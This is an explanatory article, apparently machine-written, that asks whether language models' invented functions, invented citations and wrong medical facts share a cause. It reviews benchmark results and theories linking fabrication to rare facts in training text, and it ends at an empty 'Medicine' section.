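# Do invented code, invented citations and wrong medical facts from language models have one cause?

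## What would it mean for the three failures to share a cause?

A large language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, how to continue any text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Programmers ask them for code, researchers ask them for references, and patients and clinicians ask them about drugs. Some of the answers contain functions that don't exist, papers nobody published, or wrong facts about real treatments. These errors are usually called "hallucinations", but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 40% of the researchers preferred "fabrication". That term is plainer, and it covers any output that presents something nonexistent or untrue as real.

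If the three failures share a cause, a team that stops a model from inventing functions has probably made the model's drug advice safer too. Otherwise, the team has improved the code but learned very little about the model's medical errors.

### Three examples

Pandas is a library (a package of ready-made code) for handling tables of data in the programming language Python. A model asked to load a file in the JSONL format may write `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")`. Pandas has no such function; it reads these files through `read_json` with an extra setting. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test covering law, research questions, medical guidelines and coding, gives this call as an example of an invented function. The name looks right because pandas does have `read_csv`, `read_json` and `read_excel`.

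In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature for the journal *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examined an AI-generated reference to a paper that does not exist. The reference lists the paper as "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", by Schleider, Abel and Weisz, in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, pages 351 to 378. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The volume fits the year, and the page numbers fit the volume. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, starts like this journal's other DOIs but does not link to any article.

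The wrong dose comes from *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), which tested six free chatbots on three kidney cases between July and September 2025. One case was a two-year-old weighing 10 kg, on continuous dialysis, who needed the antibiotic meropenem. In one run, Claude answered 320 to 400 mg a day. The team's reading of the literature gave 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day, or 800 to 1,200 mg for this child, so Claude's answer was between a quarter and a half of the proper dose.

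The function and the paper do not exist, whereas meropenem is a real drug that the answer describes wrongly. This difference makes invented citations easier to measure than wrong doses. Because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, could audit 111 million references in four large collections of scientific papers. The share of references that matched no known work was steady until late 2022 and then climbed. From the excess over the old level, they estimate 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025, assuming the trend up to August held for the rest of the year. Auditing doses on that scale would be far harder. Hambrick and colleagues had to establish a proper answer by agreement among specialists before they could mark anything wrong, and they note that experts often recommend a range.

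The asymmetry does not match the three areas exactly, though. Fan and colleagues also list the call `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)`, where the function is real but the setting is not. That looks more like a wrong dose than an invented package. For references, they distinguish a reference failure, where the source does not exist or the details misidentify it, from a content failure, where the source is real but does not support the claim. In their example, a model cites SimpleQA, a real set of test questions, and describes it as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although its designers required answers that do not change over time.

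In medicine, too, language models both make false statements about real things and invent things that don't exist. In March 2026, Huang, Sun and colleagues collected chatbot answers for *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* (2026). ChatGPT's answer was that patients could take the HIV drug ainuovirine with or without food, but they should take it on an empty stomach. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a test on neurocritical care, more than one in four generated citations matched no real publication, and the inventions included whole clinical trials. So if a study finds that code fabrications behave differently from medical ones, the difference may come from comparing inventions with false statements about real things. A fairer comparison would be between invented functions and invented trials, or between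 wrong settings and wrong doses.

### How a model produces an answer

Given the text so far, a language model calculates a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The model produces `read_jsonl` as a few tokens, and no step involves checking the pandas documentation. The randomness also explains why the same question can get different answers. When Hambrick and colleagues gave the same chatbot the same case three times, the recommended daily dose varied by 50% on average for OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, and by 469% for ChatGPT.

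A useful answer has to name something that is present when models fabricate and absent, or at least weaker, when they do not. Hambrick and colleagues come close to calling token prediction the common cause when they describe the variation in doses as "a predictable consequence of model design". But token prediction also produces correct doses, so it cannot by itself explain why one dose is right and another wrong. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, relays a theorem that for any computable language model, there is some possible set of correct answers that the model will get wrong somewhere. The theorem covers all three failures, but it holds for every model and every subject, so it cannot explain why a model fabricates in some cases and not in others.

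Training happens in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for success. The finished model's stored knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone (the numbers that training sets). Retrieval means giving the model documents or search results to use while it answers. The three opening examples are easiest to understand as failures of stored knowledge, but fabrication also occurs with retrieval switched on. Huang and colleagues, for example, found it in tests where every chatbot had internet access enabled.

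Researchers can also look inside a model while it runs. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and its activity is one number that rises or falls with the text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states or neuron activity to predict something else, which in this subject is usually whether an output is false. The common score for a probe, or any other detector, is the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen false output higher than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A good probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. AUROC only measures ranking, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if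 fabrications are rare.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A calibrated model can still fabricate, since it may state a 30% guess as flatly as a certainty. Abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know", is a separate skill. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

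### Errors of other kinds

Some errors look like fabrication but probably have other causes. Fan and colleagues set aside reasoning errors (their example is 1+1=3), stale training data, and searches that retrieve the wrong documents. A model that gives last decade's guideline has reproduced its training text correctly, and the remedy is newer text. Another such error occurs when a model is given the right document but writes a summary that contradicts it.

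These distinctions are harder to draw in real answers. The meropenem answer also made a tenfold arithmetic error when it converted the dose. For a 10 kg child, 320 to 400 mg a day is 1.3 to 1.7 mg per kilogram per hour, but the answer gave 13 to 17. The dose itself was too low, and the text doesn't show why. A study that only counts wrong medical answers will not separate these two errors.

Fabricated citations that look alike may also have different causes. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Sixty-six were invented outright and 27 blended real details with false ones. One that Ansari counted among the 66, a supposed paper called "Neuralrgb-d", appears word for word in the reference list of an early version of another paper. Ansari suspects that the model learned the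 false reference from its training data and repeated it. If so, this was closer to copying than to invention, although a reader could not have told it apart from the other 65.

So neither a similar appearance nor a shared label is evidence of a common cause. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" broadened from machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, to unsupported details in summaries, to any fluent falsehood. The paper proposes a single definition, under which a model hallucinates when its output implies a claim that is false in the "world" the task treats as the standard, whether that is a document, a database or the real world. This may well make measurement more consistent, but it doesn't establish a single mechanism, just as defining fever in one line doesn't mean it has one cause.

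The best reason for caution comes from Kim and colleagues, who asked two small models general-knowledge questions and reworded each question up to 30 ways. They classed a confident error as recoverable if any rewording produced the right answer and persistent if none did. When the prompt did not invite the models to admit uncertainty, 62% of the questions they got wrong had recoverable errors and 36% had persistent ones. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed both kinds about a third of the time. However, 29.5% of the detected recoverable errors were corrected, compared with 3.9% of the detected persistent ones. These differences appeared within one kind of task, and the study did not test code, citations or medicine. It is quite possible, then, that errors within each of the three areas have several causes, rather than each area having its own.

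### Three levels at which a cause can be shared

Cossio lists seventeen causes under data, model and prompt, and *HIDE and Seek* (2025) divides causes similarly into data, architecture and the way the software picks tokens. To find out whether two failures share a cause, it is more useful to ask at what level they might have the same origin.

One such level is training statistics, meaning what the training text contains and how often. For example, one theory is that models fabricate when a fact is rare in that text. If that is right, `read_jsonl` and the missing Annual Review paper have the same explanation, and the meropenem dose may too.

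The shared cause could also be an internal computation, with the same neurons or the same pattern in the hidden states involved whenever a model fabricates. For instance, a model might have one internal check on whether it has a fact stored, and that check might fail in the same way for functions, papers and doses.

Models also face pressure to answer from post-training, from the tests that developers try to do well on, and from instructions in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues explain this pressure by comparing it to exam marking. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. The calculation is the same whether the question is about Python or antibiotics.

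The three failures can share a cause at one level and have different causes at another. Kalai and colleagues point out that their statistical analysis does not rely on next-word prediction or on Transformers, the network design behind today's language models. Their argument is therefore very general, but it cannot establish what happens inside any particular model. For example, `read_jsonl` and the invented paper might both be absent from the training text, but unfamiliar paper titles might set off some internal signal while a function name assembled from very common pieces does not. The two failures would then share a cause in the training statistics but differ in their internal computation. Alternatively, meropenem doses might appear in the training text many times with conflicting values, while the paper never appears. The statistics would then differ, but a model that had learned always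 to give an answer would fail on both because of the same pressure to answer.

Causes at different levels can also work together. Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrications arise from the statistics of the first training stage and survive post-training because of how tests are marked.

### What each answer predicts

The question can be answered only if the two views predict different things. Here, transfer means how well a detector or fix developed on one kind of fabrication works on another without retraining.

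| Evidence | If there is a single cause | If the causes are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Models that fabricate a lot in one area do so in the others, beyond what general ability explains | A model can do well in one area and badly in another |
| Internal signals | A probe trained on invented functions also picks out invented papers and wrong doses | AUROC falls towards 0.5 when the probe moves to a new area |
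| Confidence | Low confidence accompanies all three to a similar degree | Some kinds come with low confidence and others with high |
| Retrieval | The right documents cut all three by similar proportions | Retrieval nearly removes one kind and leaves another in place |
| Fixes | Training or prompting that reduces one kind reduces the others | A fix helps only in the area where its developers built it |

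The rows concern different levels. Probes test internal computation, while a fix that rewards abstention mostly tests the pressure to answer. Mixed results across the two columns would therefore not be contradictory.

The evidence in each row can also mislead. Stronger models do better at most things, so error rates that rise and fall together are weak evidence of a shared cause unless the comparison accounts for general ability. The rates may also be on different scales. In Fan and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode on, 74.0% of the model's claims about medical guidelines failed, while 32.2% of its coding responses contained at least one invented item. They concluded from a separate test with short questions that fabrication "does not seem to be domain-dependent", but that test covered arts, geography, history, research papers and science, not code or medicine.

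A probe that fails to transfer may have learned what Python code looks like rather than anything about falsehood. Retrieval can give unequal results because a package index shows immediately whether a package exists, while the right dose for a toddler on dialysis may not be in any single document. Transfer of a fix is probably the most persuasive of the five, since it involves changing something and observing the effect, but it can also mislead. Kalai and colleagues mention a degenerate model that only outputs "I don't know". It would never invent a function, a paper or a dose, but that would be no reason to think the three failures had one cause.

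## Do models that fabricate in one area also fabricate in the others?

If invented functions, invented papers and wrong medical facts had a single cause, a model that produces many of one should produce many of the others. HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, comes closest to checking this, since it tests the same models on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. Models that fabricate more on its research questions nearly always fabricate more on its medical questions, but the connection with coding is weaker. These results depend heavily on what counts as a fabrication in each area.

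### What HalluHard counts as a fabrication

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 200 on coding and 250 in each of the other three areas. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. GPT-5-mini also wrote exam-style medical questions from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. One medical question is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer and their typical targets. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

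Each conversation has three turns. The tested model answers the opening question, and a second language model, playing the user, reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. In the legal, research and medical areas, every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

A judging system built on GPT-5-mini then picks out the cited claims, and Fan and colleagues sample five from each answer. The system searches for each cited source and opens the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim passes only if the source exists as described and fully supports it. To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge's verdicts matched the students' consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content, so the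 judge is a little less reliable than a person who has read the paper.

Code rarely comes with citations, so there the judge reads the whole response and looks for three kinds of error:

- a command that installs a package or version that does not exist, such as `pip install pandas-pro==9.4.1`
- an import of a non-existent package, or of a non-existent function from a real package
- a call to a non-existent function, or to a real function with an invented setting.

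One such error anywhere makes the whole response a fabrication.

### How the areas compare

The table gives results for ten of the 15 configurations (each a model in a particular mode) that Fan and colleagues ran with web search off. The newest of these models came out in December 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how often today's leading models fabricate, but they are more useful for comparing areas.

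| Model, search off | Legal (% of claims) | Research (% of claims) | Medical (% of claims) | Coding (% of responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
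| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |

With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower failure rate than GPT-5.2 on coding (25.7% against 36.8%) but a higher one on medical guidelines (85.6% against 72.7%). A hospital that chose between them by their coding results would have picked the model that did worse on medical guidelines.

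Despite such reversals, the configurations generally rank similarly across the three areas. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items, with 1 meaning that the orders are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. Across the published rates of all 15 configurations, the rank correlation is about 0.96 between research and medical, 0.79 between research and coding, and 0.72 between medical and coding.

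The correlation of 0.72 is uncertain because it comes from only fifteen configurations. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, and six of them are versions of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. The two DeepSeek configurations also make a large difference. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.2 is in the middle of the field on research questions but has the highest fabrication rate in coding. Without DeepSeek, the correlation with coding rises to 0.93 for research and 0.87 for medical. Most of the models therefore rank similarly across areas, but DeepSeek's model fabricates much more in code than its other results would suggest.

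### What the correlations can show

The 0.96 correlation between the research and medical areas is not very surprising, because the two measure nearly the same thing. In both, the judge checks whether a cited document exists and supports the claim. A model that correctly stated how a cancer drug works, but cited a guideline that does not cover the point, would fail, so the medical rate is not the share of medical statements that are false. The correlation shows that models that cite papers badly also tend to cite guidelines badly, but not whether they also give more wrong doses.

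Coding is scored differently from the other areas. Its rate is the share of responses that contain an invented item, whereas the medical rate is the share of individual claims that fail. If each coding response contained five checkable items that failed independently, Opus 4.5's rate of 25.7% of responses would mean that about 6% of items were invented. Conversely, if 85.6% of medical claims fail, nearly every medical answer with five claims contains at least one failure. The gap between coding and medicine would therefore probably be wider on a common scale than the table suggests.

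The scoring could also change the order of the models. A single error fails a coding response, so a model that writes longer programs has more chances to fail, whereas in the other areas five claims are sampled however long the answer is. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the weaker correlations with coding. The legal rates correlate with the coding rates at 0.86, about as strongly as with the medical rates (0.88), even though the judge scores legal answers claim by claim.

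Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures on the research questions separately for two models, so invented papers can be compared with invented functions. With search off, GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a reference failure in 28.1% of claims and a content failure in 73.8%. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 38.6% and 83.9%. Most of the research failures are therefore closer to a wrong dose than to an invented function. If only reference failures count, GPT-5.2 does better than Opus on papers but worse on code (32.2% against 25.7%). This is some evidence for separate causes, but it comes from two models and the difference in scoring remains.

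The areas also show a similar pattern of errors. Content failures outnumber reference failures in every area, and in code, invented calls outnumber invented packages. In both cases, the model gets the details wrong more often than the name. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles and function names appear all over the web, while the details of a paper or function often appear only in the full source. If so, the areas would share a cause in the training statistics, regardless of how the models work internally.

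### General ability

General ability could produce these correlations without any shared cause, since a larger model may store more functions, papers and guidelines. From GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, the coding rate falls from 71.0% to 54.7% to 50.3%, and the research rate falls from 96.9% to 92.6% to 91.1%. The medical rate falls from 95.3% to 92.7% and then stays level.

Comparing a model with itself can reduce this problem. HalluHard tests three models with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). If reasoning acted on a single cause, fabrication rates in the different areas should rise or fall together.

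With reasoning, GPT-5's fabrication rates fell together, by 3.8 points in research and by about 9 each in medicine and coding. GPT-5.2's rate fell by 12.9 points in law and by between 4 and 5 in research and coding, but rose by 1.3 in medicine. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose by 6.8 points in coding and fell by 1.5 or less in the other areas. Changes of a point or two could easily be sampling noise, and Fan and colleagues see no meaningful difference between the two DeepSeek modes. Still, of the three models, only GPT-5 fit the pattern expected from a single cause.

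Even within coding, reasoning cut GPT-5's fabrication rate in Elixir from 62.0% to 48.7% but raised it in Python from 28.7% to 34.7%. An average for coding hides differences as large as many of those between subjects. Web search cut Opus 4.5's medical rate to 29.2% but slightly raised its coding rate, to 29.0%.

### Errors over a conversation

Fabrication becomes more common as the conversation goes on in the legal, research and medical areas, but less common in coding. At first sight, this looks like good evidence for different causes.

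Fan and colleagues argue that in the areas with citations, the models build on their own mistakes because each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. In the research area, they found that GPT-5.2 later repeated 34 of its 166 wrong references from the first turn (about 20%), while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%). Repeating references at Opus's rate can hardly explain much of a rise in mistakes, although an early mistake could also make later, different mistakes more likely.

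A model's own errors can't be the whole explanation, because coding should then get worse too. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to what the simulated user asks. A coding conversation tends to start with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. In the other areas, a natural follow-up may well ask for a more specific case or finding, which is harder to cite correctly. The opposite trends may therefore come from the questions rather than from any difference in how models produce code and citations.

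### Obscure items and invented items

HalluHard's questions are hard, so a high hallucination rate could mean that a model invents readily or that few models could have answered correctly. To tell these explanations apart, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions on arts, geography, history, research papers and science. For arts and research papers, they used the same question templates for obscure real items and invented ones. One question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which does not exist.

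The models fabricated more about the obscure real items than about the invented ones, on which they were more likely to abstain. The differences between subjects were small. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure real title has a few traces, enough to make a guess worthwhile. On this evidence, fabrication depends more on how well known an item is than on its subject, which would favour a cause that all the areas share.

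However, the comparison between subjects is imperfect, because the geography, history and science questions mix extremely obscure facts with invented ones and so may differ in difficulty. The test also starts from an item the user has named, so a model that declines to describe a non-existent paper might still invent one when asked for five references. Reasoning had mixed effects here too. GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning on, while DeepSeek's model tended to abstain less.

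### Knowledge and willingness to guess

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact and answers instead of abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures these two things separately. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its first edition, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions with short, exact answers in six domains, including health and software engineering. One question is which type of error JavaScript produces when a program uses the `delete` operator on `super.prop`.

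The models have no tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A grading model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The test's "hallucination rate" leaves out the correct answers:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

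It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. A third number, the index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

Any two of these numbers are enough to calculate how a model would do on 100 typical questions. The table shows this for four models from the first edition and two from the current one, version 1.1, using the results that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed on 1 November 2026.

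| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | November 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | November 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

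(Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.)

In 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than half their accuracy but gave fewer wrong answers than either. Among newer models, higher accuracy still did not always mean fewer wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model in the November 2026 results but gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

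The two editions aren't directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. The company also upgraded its grading models in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But removing easy questions lowers most scores, so the rise in the best index from 4.8 to 54 within a year mostly reflects better models.

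Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Some models with high scores on the company's index of general ability, such as MiniMax M2, did badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so much. Willingness to guess is therefore partly independent of general ability. It could be a cause that the areas share, since a model that tends to guess about JavaScript might well tend to guess about anatomy.

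Confirming this would take hallucination rates for each subject, but Jackson and colleagues compare subjects by the index, which combines knowledge with guessing. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in software engineering and Grok 4 in health. They sensibly conclude that users should choose a model by subject, but a change of leader is weak evidence of separate causes. HalluHard also has different leaders in research and medicine, yet the rank correlation between those areas is 0.96. Grok 4 could have led in health because it had learned more medical facts, even if it was just as ready to guess about medicine as about software.

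## Do all three follow from how rarely a fact appears in training text?

Few texts give the right dose of meropenem for a toddler on dialysis. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will get many such facts wrong even if everything in its training text is true. They argue separately that tests reward guessing.

If language models make these errors because the relevant facts are rare in training text, then invented functions, invented papers and wrong medical facts could share a cause. In all three areas, models do know common facts better than rare ones. But the theory fits invented citations better than invented function names, and it doesn't explain some medical errors at all.

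### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that a model that is bad at judging validity must also be bad at producing valid statements.

To do this, they turn the language model itself into a judge. The judge accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above a threshold, and rejects the rest. The threshold is one divided by the number of plausible false statements. Half of the judge's test consists of true statements, in the proportions in which they occur in text, and half consists of false statements picked at random. The first result is then

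$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err<sub>iiv</sub> (for "is it valid") is the judge's error rate. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose a model has never read a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that, so δ is zero and the judge rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the judge's error rate is one half. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

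If the birthday appears many times in the training text, the model puts nearly all the probability on the true date. The judge then makes no mistakes, so the formula no longer implies that the model must make errors.

The argument also predicts which errors a base model should avoid. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, contrasts one-off facts with regularities such as grammar and spelling, which a model can learn from other examples. It adds that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because they all appear repeatedly in the training text.

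### The singleton rate

Under the theory, predicting how often a base model will fabricate requires an estimate of how much the training text leaves out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the text alone. For birthdays, the estimate is the share of birthday statements that are the only mention of that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate.

Suppose a text contains 1,000 birthday statements. Of these, 800 repeat the birthdays of 50 famous people, and the other 200 each give the birthday of someone whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 20%, because it is the share of statements (200 of 1,000), not of people (200 of 250). If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the text does not contain that birthday. A new statement from the same source is much like the removed one, so about 20% of new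 statements will give birthdays that are not in the text.

A base model imitates its training text, so it will state birthdays of that kind about as often as the text does, and it will nearly always get them wrong. The theorem for this case holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements, and min |E<sub>c</sub>| is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question.

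With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million statements, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million statements, the third term grows to nearly 12 points, and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%. The 1,000 statements in the example are far too few for the theorem to guarantee any errors.

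Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated learner can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, at no more than about 20.1% in the example with 100 million statements. A real model may do worse, but this argument can't show that every calibrated model must. Kalai and Vempala had proved a similar pair of results in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a simpler setting without questions or "I don't know" answers.

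### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where knowing one person's doesn't help you work out another's. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users ask about things in the same proportions as they appear in the text. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where these last three assumptions fail.

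The theorem allows the model to answer "I don't know", which can also appear in the training text. But a calibrated base model gives that answer only about as often as it appears in the training text in the same situation, and people rarely write down that they don't know a stranger's birthday.

Calibration is therefore the assumption that matters most. In the theorem, δ is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the same statements occur in real text. Suppose these statements make up 30% of the model's output but 40% of the text. Raising all their probabilities would improve the model's predictions, so ordinary training tends to close the gap. A model that only outputs "I don't know" can avoid errors despite the theorem because its δ is very large.

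Post-training can break calibration, so the prediction from the singleton rate applies to base models, not to finished assistants such as ChatGPT. Miao and Kearns tested the prediction in simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). Fabrication rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once. They then deliberately disturbed calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, and fabrication fell by half in some cases. These results are good evidence for the theorem's logic, although real training text is much messier than a simulation.

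The singleton rate for real functions, papers or drugs would be hard to measure, since that would require counting every fact in the training text. Researchers have mostly tested a weaker prediction, that models are more accurate on facts that appear more often. Nearly any theory of learning predicts this, so a positive result supports a shared cause in the training statistics but doesn't confirm the theorem.

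### Citations

A reference is close to an arbitrary fact, because a paper's authors and first page can't be inferred from its title. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

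Niimi used a paper's citation count on Google Scholar as a stand-in for how often its details appear in the training text. Each reference to a real paper was scored by its similarity to the correct reference, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). On the fitted line, the score is about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000, and 0.94 for one with 10,000.

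Niimi also reports two thresholds. The first, at about 90 citations, is the midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve, which Niimi interprets as the start of a shift from assembling references to recalling them. The second is at roughly 1,200 citations, above which Niimi says the model reproduces references almost word for word. But the second threshold is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group (1,248), and Niimi also lists faulty references to papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. It is therefore safer to assume that accuracy rises gradually with citation count than that it changes sharply at two points.

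The model learns some parts of a reference before others. Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors began to get more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. The theory would predict this, since a blog post or lecture may well mention a paper's title and first author, but the volume rarely appears outside reference lists.

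The year of publication had almost no relation to citation count (r = 0.04). Niimi attributes this to the model estimating the year from the topic instead of recalling it. The prompt may also be responsible, because it asked for recent papers and its template used 2023 as the sample year. Niimi prints four faulty references beside the correct ones, and the wrong year is 2023 in all four.

A more serious limitation for the question of invented papers is that the study's correlation leaves out the 17 inventions, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citations. Niimi's results show that GPT-4.1 describes little-cited papers less accurately, but they don't directly show that rarity makes it invent papers.

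Frequency does seem to affect what goes into an invented reference. Zhao and colleagues matched author names in non-existent references to real researchers, and found that these researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. A model that lacks the right name apparently tends to use a common one instead.

### Code

The best evidence on code comes from *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks. Each task needs one particular function for controlling Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The model receives the start of a program and a comment describing the next step, and has to write the function call. The call passes if it uses the right function with settings that the function accepts.

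Jain and colleagues counted how often each function's name appears in relevant files of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. The table shows the percentage of calls that were valid when the models had no documentation.

| Model | Common functions (over 100 appearances) | Medium (11–100) | Rare (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.4 | 37.3 | 11.6 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8 | 57.3 | 24.7 |
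| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2 | 70.0 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |

StarCoder2 tests the theory most directly, because it is a base model trained on The Stack v2. The larger version scores only about 4 points higher than the smaller one on common functions, but 20 points higher on functions of medium frequency and 13 points higher on rare ones. Larger models evidently need fewer examples to learn a function. Complexity is unlikely to explain the differences between the groups, since Jain and colleagues chose functions with a similar spread of required settings for each group.

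Of GPT-4o's failures on rare functions, 53% were calls to functions that do not exist, 34% were calls to the right function with the wrong settings, and 13% were calls to a real function that does something else. About a third of all its answers on rare functions used an invented function. These models are now more than two years old, and newer ones have probably learned many of the functions that were rare in 2024, so the change in failure rate as functions get rarer is more informative than the percentages themselves.

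### Medicine

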